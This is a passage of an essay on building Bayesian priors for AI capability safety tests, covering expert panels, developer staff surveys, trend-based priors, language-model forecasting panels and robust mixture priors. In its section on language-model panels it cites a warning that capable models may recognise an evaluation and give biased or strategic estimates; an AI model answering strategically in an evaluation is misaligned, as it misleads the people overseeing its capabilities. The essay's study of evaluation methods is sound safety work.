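The NRC is more relaxed about conflicts of interest than EFSA. It says a potential conflict should be recorded but needn't disqualify anyone, and that no single organisation should dominate the evaluator team. It relies more on challenge and peer review. The reviewers don't have to agree with the distribution, but they must be satisfied that the evaluators have justified it.

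A sponsor may already have chosen a reactor design certified to withstand a certain amount of shaking. Experts who know this may drift towards a hazard estimate that the design can survive, so the NRC wants evaluators not to see the calculated hazard until late in the project. A developer's safety threshold could influence an AI panel in the same way. If panellists know that extra safeguards start at a success rate of 0.50, they may think about the safeguards when they should be thinking about the tasks. An evaluator can avoid mentioning the threshold, but this won't help if the developer has published it.

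Even if the roles are divided, a developer can mislead the panel by leaving things out. The organisers could reduce this risk by giving every developer the same list of questions, including one about the model's best internal result on similar tasks, and by letting a reviewer inspect the underlying records.

### What developers' own staff surveys show

Developers already use their employees' judgements as evidence about capability. When Anthropic asked seven researchers about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, none thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's work. By early 2026, most of the company's automated tests of research ability had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't automate AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he was alarmed the company went ahead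 on this basis.

METR examined the survey in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same option as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never answered the question directly. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations and thought such follow-ups could push answers down.

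Following up only with the five people who gave high answers can bias the count even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose two of the five had misunderstood the question and answered too high, and two of the other 11 had misunderstood it and answered too low. The correct total would still be five, but the company would correct only the first two errors and report three.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level at issue, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, a description of how much each respondent had used the model, and either an answer option below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

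METR also doubts that employees are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work, because the developers in its own trial overestimated how much AI helped them. That mistake makes a model look more capable, but the wording and the follow-ups could make it look less capable. An analyst can't correct for both by adding or subtracting a few points.

In the end, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low. But it based this conclusion mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research. A panel that meets before the first outside test has no such evidence.

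Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't talk to them. It concluded that the results were consistent with the model being unable to replace such an employee. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being able to do so, and he thinks they didn't.

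By Bayes' rule, this disagreement depends on how often staff would notice if the model could replace a junior colleague, which nobody has measured. Suppose each employee has a 5% chance of answering yes if the model can't replace one, and a 30% chance of noticing and answering yes if it can. Exactly one yes among 18 independent answers is then about 30 times more probable if the model can't, which is strong evidence that it can't. But if only 10% would notice and answer yes, that result is just 1.25 times more probable, and the survey provides almost no evidence either way.

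These surveys also asked a different question from the one a panel would answer. The employees had already used the model, and they judged whether it could do a job rather than how many tasks it would solve. Staff forecasts would be more useful if employees gave full probability distributions for a specified set of tasks, as in the sample question in an earlier section.

### Should developers be full members?

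The best argument for giving developers a vote is that they can't convey everything they know in a presentation. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing its researchers mainly from daily experience with the model, and it admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to others. Some of its other evidence was too sensitive to publish. An engineer who has watched a model work for weeks may have a good sense of what it can do without being able to explain fully why.

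A biased expert can also improve an average. Suppose the outsiders' combined estimate typically misses the true success rate by 0.12. An employee's estimate has a random error of only 0.06 but is also 0.10 too low. If the two random errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a typical error of

√(0.05² + (0.12² + 0.06²)/4) ≈ 0.084

This is clearly better than 0.12. The employee's bias would have to reach about 0.20 before the outsiders did better alone.

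However, the calculation assumes that the outsiders learn nothing from the employee. If a hearing can reduce their error from 0.12 to below 0.084, the panel gets a better estimate without giving the employee a vote. Adding more employees wouldn't help much, because people at one company are likely to share the same bias, and averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. In a SHELF meeting, an employee might also have far more influence than a single vote would give them, because the others can't check claims about private results and may defer to the one person who has seen them.

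The case for excluding developers is strongest when the prior will affect a decision about their own model. Readers can't tell a sincere low estimate from one meant to protect a launch date, and the evaluator can't prove to them which it was. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe similarly thought that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it had previously provided services to.

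On balance, developers should give evidence and answer questions but have no vote on the prior for their own model. If the evidence is confidential, panellists can sign a nondisclosure agreement, as METR did, provided the developer can remove only sensitive details and can't block the result. The developer's staff can also record their own distribution before the test, which the analyst would leave out of the main prior and compare with the result afterwards. After several models, the evaluator would start to see whether staff forecasts are more accurate than the panel's and whether they tend to be too high or too low, and could then reconsider whether developers should vote.

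## Would past test results or language models give a better prior than a human panel?

A human panel takes weeks to organise, and the people who know most about a new model often have a stake in the answer. An evaluator could instead calculate a prior from earlier models' test results, or ask language models the panel's questions.

### Turning earlier results into a prior

In the running example, the previous release solved 10% of the hacking tasks. Suppose that was 20 out of 200. The crudest way to use this result would be to give the new model a Beta(20, 180) prior, as though it had made those 200 attempts itself. A 20-task test of the new model could hardly change this prior, even though the data behind it came from a different model.

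Analysts therefore discount old data. To build a *power prior*, they multiply the old successes and failures by a number between 0 and 1. For example, multiplying 20 successes and 180 failures by 0.1 gives 2 and 18, and so a Beta(2, 18) prior, which carries as much weight as results from 20 tasks.

Discounting widens the prior but leaves its mean at 10%, and few people expect a new release to be no better than the last one. To move the centre, the analyst can use a *random-effects model*, which treats the gain from each release to the next as a draw from a shared distribution and predicts the next draw. Suppose five earlier releases from several developers gained 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 over their predecessors on the log-odds scale. The average gain is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The prior for the new model's log-odds is then a normal distribution with

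mean = x + g

variance = s² + τ² + τ²/k

Here x is the previous release's log-odds, s is its standard error, g is the average of the k gains and τ is their standard deviation. The last term accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the average gain from five releases. The mean is −2.20 + 0.90 = −1.30, and the standard deviation is 0.53, the same as the panel's.

| Prior | Median | 90% interval | Posterior mean after 12 of 20 solved |
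|---|---|---|---|
| Old results, discounted to a tenth | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Old results plus the usual gain | 0.21 | 0.10 to 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Human panel | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0.45 |

The second row assumes that the previous release attempted 200 tasks. If it had attempted only 20 and solved two, the interval would run from 0.06 to 0.54. Both intervals should be a little wider, since five gains give only a rough estimate of τ.

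Medical researchers also build priors from past results. *Had Enough of Experts?* (Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues) mentions the *meta-analytic-predictive prior*, which uses past trials to reduce the number of patients a new trial needs. But a drug trial's control group should do about as well this year as last year, while AI models keep improving. AI evaluators also need results from several earlier models on the same test under the same conditions, and a new private test may have results from only one.

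### Capability indices

An evaluator with few results on a private test can borrow information from public ones. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts models on a single scale even if they took different benchmarks. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

log-odds of success = α(C − D)

If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links their results. With enough overlap, an analyst can estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together on one scale. An evaluator could then place a private test on that scale by running it on a few older models whose abilities are known.

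Suppose those runs give the hacking test a slope of 0.2 log-odds per index point. If the previous release scores 155 on the index and the new one scores 160, the log-odds rise by 1.0 and the predicted success rate goes from 10% to 23%. The evaluator still needs an index score for the new model, which may have to come from the developer's own benchmark results. Because the index rates each model's ability with a single number, it can't show that a developer has trained a model especially hard on hacking.

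### A weak prior from public results

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tried a much simpler prior in a competition to predict whether an AI system would succeed on items from a benchmark, given between 0 and 31 of its results on other items. They gave each system a Beta prior with a weight of two tasks. Its mean was the system's average success rate across public benchmarks, or a general average of about 0.51 if they had too little data on the system. The public data contained 17.7 million responses.

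Their entry's average squared error was 0.188, 24.6% below the 0.25 from always answering 50%. However, most of that gain seems to come from the revealed results rather than the prior. In a separate public test with 79 system-benchmark pairs, the fitted means scored 0.2003, while a mean of 0.5 for every system scored 0.1996. Before any results came in, the fitted means did slightly worse than always answering 50%.

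Giving the fitted means more weight made the predictions worse, raising the error from 0.209 at a weight of 8 tasks to 0.229 at a weight of 32. This is a reason not to give loosely related data the weight of 20 tasks, but it isn't a fair test of a prior built from earlier models' results on the same tasks. Ergun and colleagues averaged each system's results over other benchmarks without allowing for how hard the new one was. In the public test, the predictions for 46 of the 79 combinations also fell back on the general average, so they used almost no information about the particular system.

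A prior with a weight of two is safe because its influence fades quickly. After 20 results, it has only 9% of the influence on the estimate. An evaluator who wants the prior to make up for a short test needs a better source of information.

### The jump on AISI's hardest cyber range

Even results from the same test can mislead. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built to imitate a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in.

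AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last one. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

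Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 12 times, and an analyst had added those failures to a flat prior for GPT-6 Astra. The resulting prior, Beta(1, 13), gives 11 successes out of 11 a probability of about one in 2.5 million. If the analyst had counted the 12 failures as one, the probability would still have been only one in 78. Under the flat prior alone, it is one in 12.

A capability index might not have helped either. In July, The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.61 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.01. Anyone who treated that small difference as the normal gain between releases would have expected little from the next release, although comparing against a "Pro" version probably understates the gain.

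Such jumps may occur partly because an attack on a network has many steps. If a model gets each of 30 necessary steps right 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack about once in 800 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about three times in four. An evaluator should therefore record how far earlier models got, because a model that reaches step 25 and one that fails at step 2 both score zero but warrant very different priors for the next release.

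Human judgement doesn't seem to have done better in this case. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". AISI's staff knew the range better than any outside panel could have. It would be more useful to know what probability they had given to a model solving it by December.

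### What outsiders misjudge

Analysts sometimes predict a model's performance from the amount of computing power used to train it, but outsiders usually have to estimate that amount and can be wrong. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in the December post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

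In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) was surprised by the figure and worried that it undermines plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only about "most" of them.

An error that affects every model equally does little harm to a forecast. If outsiders overestimate all models' computing power by a factor of three, they can still learn how scores rise when computing power doubles. The forecast goes wrong when a developer improves its algorithms, because the new model scores higher than its computing power would suggest.

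Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use *pretraining loss* to help decide when to slow down. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan considers it a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it misses whatever the later stage adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

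| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. With the slope of 0.2 from the hacking example, the ten-point gain from 3.5 to 3.7 would raise a success rate from 10% to 45%. An outsider who knew only that the two models had the same loss would have predicted no gain.

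Better information may be hard to get from the developer. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

### Trends against panels on AI tests

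In the forecasting tournament, which covered many subjects, the median forecasts did no better than a simple trend. There is little direct evidence on whether trends beat panels on AI tests.

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark from the forecasting surveys, allows a rough comparison between extrapolating past results and asking experts. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% in the summer of 2025, a gain of 2.4 on the log-odds scale in about eight months. At that pace, it would have reached about 52% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The actual scores were 41% and 94%. The LEAP experts had predicted 31% for the end of 2025, so their error was about as large as the trend's. But they had expected only 55% by the end of 2027, and the trend was much more accurate over the longer period.

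This comparison makes the trend look like a better predictor than it is. It uses two points, chosen after the results were known, and Epoch AI corrected many of the benchmark's problems in between. More importantly, nearly all of the early gain came with o3, so a line from o3 to the best model that summer would have been almost flat. Calculating a trend also requires expert judgement about where it starts, which models to include and what scale to use, even if nobody records these choices as judgements.

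### What people can add to a trend

A panel can notice that the next release differs from the last five. The developer may have adopted a new training method, or the evaluator's engineers may have built much better tools for this test. Experts may also know that an old score was low because a tool was broken, which would make the usual gain look too large. They can also point out that a model which failed at step 25 might need only a small improvement to finish.

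The experts can do this only if they see the trend, but showing them a prediction may anchor them to it. A sensible compromise is to include the earlier scores in the dossier but withhold the calculated prior until the experts have given their private distributions. The facilitator then shows the prior to the group and asks anyone who disagrees to explain why the new model should gain more or less than usual. In the running example, the panel's median of 0.30 implies a gain of 1.35 on the log-odds scale, 50% larger than the average of 0.9. If the experts can't explain the difference, they should probably move towards the 0.21 implied by the average gain.

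After that, the analyst mustn't multiply the panel's prior by the calculated one. The experts have already used the old scores, so this would count them twice. It would also shrink the 90% interval to 0.16 to 0.39, narrower than either prior's on the log-odds scale. An equal-weight linear pool gives 0.12 to 0.47, which keeps the disagreement. (Later sections cover priors that set aside some probability for a surprise.)

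When a new model resembles its predecessors and several of them have taken the same test, a prior calculated from their scores takes almost no work to produce and is hard for a human panel to improve on. A panel is more useful when the old scores are all zero or when something important has changed.

### Running a Delphi panel with language models

If experts are scarce, an evaluator could ask language models instead. *Scalable Delphi* uses them for the whole method. Five copies of a language model each receive the evidence and a persona, such as a malware analyst or a defensive security specialist. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, and another copy acts as organiser between rounds. According to the paper, a three-round study with people typically takes three to four months.

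One of the paper's tests comes close to the job of setting a capability prior. The researchers took published success rates from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result and asked five personas to estimate it from the rest. Each persona answered once, without discussion, and the researchers averaged the five answers. These are the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with the true rate | Average error (percentage points) | Average error from guessing the mean of the other results |
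|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | Finding, exploiting and fixing flaws in real systems | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 40 hacking competition tasks | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing 1,507 software flaws | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

Most of this accuracy depended on knowing which AI systems had taken the test. On Cybench and CyberGym, the correlation disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, and a description of the benchmark alone barely helped. Relying on the names is reasonable, because an expert would also want to know which system they were judging. But the names could also let a language model recall scores from its training data, although BountyBench and CyberGym came out after both language models' training data ended.

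An error of five points would be excellent for a human panel, but no human panel took this test. The test was also easier than predicting a new release's score, because when the researchers hid one system's score, they usually showed the language models both weaker and stronger systems. The largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden system was better than all those shown, as an evaluator should expect a new frontier model to be.

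The ranges were also too narrow to use without adjustment, since they contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. According to the paper, readers shouldn't treat them as calibrated intervals. If the errors are normally distributed, an analyst who wanted 90% intervals would have to widen the ranges by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2.

The researchers also used language models to repeat SaferAI's pilot panel on malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of Group A, the more worried human group, by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 points from Group A's and generally indicated more risk. Because the human groups disagreed so much, a model's agreement with one of them isn't strong evidence that its estimates are accurate.

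Testing a question on a language-model panel can also reveal faults before experts see it, so that they don't have to answer it again once it is corrected. When the researchers repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, the panels gave oddly low figures for ransom payments. The written reasons showed that four of the five personas had multiplied the typical payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was about the size of payments that are actually made. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

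### Priors written by language models

In 2024, Selby and colleagues asked several language models to act as experts and write the prior themselves, as a distribution such as Beta(1, 1). They compared the answers with an earlier study's interviews of six psychology researchers about typical effect sizes and correlations in their specialities. The models' Beta priors for correlations had little in common with the experts'. GPT-4 gave a symmetrical hump, while other models put most of the probability near the two ends. Asking the models to play experts from different specialities made no noticeable difference.

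The researchers also asked language models for priors on December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, and calculated how many days of real data a simple statistical model would need to predict as well as those priors. In many cases it needed none, because the priors were confident and wrong. The priors were better for some large cities, perhaps because the training data contained more about them. The training data is unlikely to contain much about a private hacking test, so a language model's priors for one may also be poor.

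These models are now very old, and *Scalable Delphi* suggests that newer ones do much better when given a good dossier. Jackson and colleagues also discuss AutoElicit, in which a language model writes priors for a statistical model and experts can add what they know in ordinary language. Its developers tested it on well-defined prediction problems, such as medical classification. In Selby and colleagues' work, a prior's confidence depended more on which language model wrote it than on the question, so an evaluator should still check the width of a model-written prior separately.

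### AI forecasters against the best humans

More recent evidence comes from forecasting contests. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI systems were catching up with the best human forecasters. The same month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best of these, from Cassi AI, searches for news, combines several language models and has another model review their reasoning. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for xAI's and Google DeepMind's systems gave values between 0.14 and 0.16.

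A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. The institute also admits it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set of questions was, and this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and therefore has a stake in the matter, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, although research shows that teams do better. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that each question had about eight superforecasters, while the company normally uses at least 16. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its chief executive, Hatch, asks for a proper competition instead.

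Two of the company's other objections matter more for capability priors. ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions, so it couldn't show whether AI systems give good distributions. The institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. Some systems are also shown prediction-market prices and copy them, which they couldn't do on an evaluator's private test because it has no market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

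Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. It compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots lost by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval for the spring difference, from a human lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4.

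The professionals still have some advantage as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. But Good Judgment's remark in July that they led "by a large margin" was already out of date. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says he thinks language models are now close to the best forecasters, though a year earlier he wrote that they couldn't compete.

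On general questions about the news, a good AI system is roughly as accurate as a good human forecaster. An evaluator who just asks a chatbot may get a less accurate forecast. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that specialised forecasting systems give about the same gain as nine months of progress in the underlying models. None of these contests tests whether a forecaster can give a well-calibrated distribution for scores on a private test with few earlier results, which is what an evaluator needs most.

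### Shared errors and old knowledge

Five personas on one language model provide less information than five experts because their errors tend to be more correlated. If the errors of every pair of n forecasts have a correlation of ρ, averaging the forecasts is as useful as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts.

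In *Scalable Delphi*, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After discussion, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. An analyst who used the final spread within one panel as the measure of uncertainty would get a prior that is far too narrow. The paper recommends looking at the first-round answers and at disagreement between models.

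Different models learn from much of the same text, so adding more of them won't necessarily help. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points lower per question than the professionals, while the best ten almost matched them. Three or four strong models from different developers would probably be enough.

A language model's training data also stops at a cut-off date. The GPT-5.1 in *Scalable Delphi* was trained on data up to September 2024, so without a dossier it would have had no information about the next year's models. Its estimates for a new release might then have relied on an out-of-date picture of what AI can do. The evaluator can fix this by supplying recent scores, though the model may still give them too little weight.

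The cut-off does allow a fair test of the panel. An evaluator can turn off web search, ask the panel about models released after that date, and compare its answers with the known results. This is harder with a human panel because people can't forget last year's scores.

### A model that judges its maker's next release

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the developer's influence. If an evaluator asked GPT-6.2 Astra to predict the next OpenAI model's hacking score, OpenAI would have trained both the forecaster and the model under test. Jackson and colleagues call this kind of problem "epistemic circularity". They warn that more capable models may recognise that an answer will be part of an evaluation, and may give biased or strategic estimates. They also think policymakers may trust a language model's estimate less than an expert's, even if the two are equally accurate.

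A model's training could also bias it in more ordinary ways. A model trained on a lot of its developer's publicity might overestimate the next release, and one trained to be modest about its own abilities might underestimate it. An evaluator could check for this by asking the same question twice, replacing the developer's name with a competitor's the second time. If the answer changes by more than the two companies' records justify, the model shouldn't be on the panel. Passing wouldn't prove that the model is unbiased, because it might recognise the release from other details in the dossier.

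The simplest precaution is to leave the developer's own models off the panel, following the rule for its employees. The evaluator should also avoid sending private tasks to any company that might train on them, which it can do by running open-weight models on its own computers. In *Scalable Delphi*, two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, were about as accurate as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. A third, Llama-4 Maverick, had an average error of 10.8 points on Cybench, more than twice the others', so an evaluator should test each model on known results before relying on it.

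## How can an evaluation be protected from a wrong prior?

In a safety test, a prior that is too low can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous capability, so the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Setting the prior too high can lead to needless restrictions, which waste money and delay useful work but are usually easier to undo than an unsafe release.

The evaluator can set the decision rule to reflect which mistake is worse. Suppose missing a dangerous capability is four times as bad as restricting a harmless model. If p is the posterior probability that the model is above the safety threshold, restricting it makes sense when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p exceeds 20%. With the 0.50 threshold from the first section, 12 successes in 20 tasks gave a p of 26% under the panel's prior and 81% under the flat prior, so both priors would now lead to restrictions.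 The US drug regulator's draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), describes a similar approach, which sets the criteria for success to minimise the expected loss. If the evaluator instead raised the prior to be on the safe side, readers could not tell what the experts believed.

A cautious rule can't fully make up for a wrong prior. If the model solves ten tasks, p is 10% under the panel's prior and 50% under the flat prior, and only the flat prior leads to restrictions. The evaluator also needs to stop a confident but mistaken panel from outweighing the test.

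### Mixing in a flat prior

A *robust mixture prior* combines the panel's distribution with a vague one, and the test results determine how much weight each gets. In the running example, the evaluator could start with 80% of the weight on Beta(6, 14) and 20% on the flat Beta(1, 1).

The first step is to calculate how probable each prior made the observed score. For s tasks solved out of n, a Beta(a, b) prior gives

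m(s) = C(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s tasks from n, and B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)! for whole numbers. For 12 out of 20, m is 0.0183 under the panel's prior. Under the flat prior it is 1/21, or 0.0476, as for every other score. Bayes' rule then updates the panel's weight, using a formula that *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives for clinical trials:

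new weight = (0.8 × 0.0183) / (0.8 × 0.0183 + 0.2 × 0.0476) ≈ 0.606

The posterior mean is the weighted average of the two separate posterior means:

0.606 × 0.450 + 0.394 × 0.591 ≈ 0.51

| Tasks solved out of 20 | Panel's weight afterwards | Posterior mean, mixture | Panel's prior alone | Flat prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
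| 12 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.004 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

When the model solves six tasks, as the panel expected, the panel's weight rises to 0.92. When it solves 18, which had a chance of about one in 20,000 under the panel's prior, the panel has almost no influence. If the model solves nothing, mixing in the flat prior lowers the estimate, so the mixture isn't always the more cautious choice.

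*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague part as a 20% chance that the prior and the data will conflict. Given how often AI forecasts have missed, an evaluator might well choose a higher weight. If each part started with a weight of 0.5, 12 successes would reduce the weight on the panel's part to 0.28 and give an estimate of 0.55.

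An evaluator can easily make the vague part too vague. Suppose the evaluator replaces the flat prior with a wider one, a Normal(0, 10) distribution on the log-odds scale. This distribution puts about 65% of its probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%, so a score of 12 out of 20 is quite improbable under it. After that score, the panel's weight would be about 0.90 instead of 0.61. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns about this effect, a form of Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) therefore recommends choosing the weight and width of the vague part together.

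### Capping the prior weight

A simpler defence is to limit how many tasks the prior can count for. If the limit is half the length of a 20-task test, the panel's Beta(6, 14) becomes Beta(3, 7), which has the same mean of 0.30 but a wider 90% interval of 0.10 to 0.55. After 12 successes, the estimate is 0.50.

The FDA suggests comparing a prior's weight with the planned size of a trial. *Evaluation of a multi-arm multi-stage Bayesian design* reanalysed a cancer trial with 40 patients in each group, limiting the priors to the weight of one, five or ten patients. With priors this small, the choice of prior had no marked effect on the results for the new treatments.

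The FDA calls a fixed discount like this static, and a mixture dynamic, because the influence of a mixture's informative part depends on how well it fits the data. The next table compares them by the typical error of the posterior mean (the square root of the average squared error) in a 20-task test:

| Prior | True rate 0.30 | True rate 0.60 | True rate 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
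| Panel, Beta(6, 14) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Capped panel, Beta(3, 7) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 80/20 mixture | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The mixture protects very well against a huge mistake in the prior but does little about a moderate one. With 80% on Beta(3, 7) and 20% on the flat prior, it gives an estimated success rate of 0.86 after 18 successes in 20 tasks, but only 0.53 after 12, because 20 tasks can't clearly distinguish a success rate of 0.60 from what the panel expected. The cap helps more with moderate mistakes, which are probably more common, so it makes sense to use both.

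### Correcting for past errors

An evaluator who has run several panels can use their record to correct the next panel. For each past panel, the evaluator subtracts the panel's median from the true log-odds and divides the result by the panel's stated standard deviation. Across many well-calibrated panels, these scores would average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.

Suppose five earlier panels scored −1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.0. The average is 1.0, so the panels tended to guess too low, and the standard deviation is 1.52, so their intervals were too narrow. The running example's prior is roughly Normal(−0.85, 0.53) on the log-odds scale, and the corrected version has

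mean = −0.85 + 1.0 × 0.53 = −0.32

standard deviation = 0.53 × 1.52 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.88

The last factor accounts for there being only five past panels. The median rises from 0.30 to 0.42, the 90% interval becomes about 0.15 to 0.76, and the prior's weight falls to the equivalent of about 6 tasks.

Shifting the median is riskier than widening the interval. With five panels, the average score of 1.0 has a standard error of 0.68, so the bias could be chance. The experts may also have already raised their new answers after reading about their earlier underestimates, in which case the analyst would correct the same mistake twice. The FDA similarly accepts a correction for bias when there is reliable evidence of its size, or at least some reason to suspect it. I would be wary of any shift without a long record of errors in one direction. Widening alone would give an interval of about 0.09 to 0.65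 around the original median.

### Testing for a conflict

*Prior-data conflict* means that the results would have been surprising if the prior were right. The usual check, which *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) traces to work by Box in 1980 and by Evans and Moshonov in 2006, calculates the total prior probability of all scores at least as improbable as the observed one. In the running example, these are the results:

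| Tasks solved out of 20 | Probability of a score at least this improbable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 11 | 11% |
| 12 | 4.4% |
| 18 | 0.006% |

With a 5% cut-off, the check would flag a conflict if the model solved no tasks or at least 12. But passing the check is weak evidence that the panel was right. A model with a true success rate of 0.60 would solve between 1 and 11 tasks about 40% of the time, and the check would then miss the panel's mistake.

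When test results conflict with the prior, the experts may have underestimated the model, or the model may have found the answers online. The evaluator should check the test for faults before blaming the panel.

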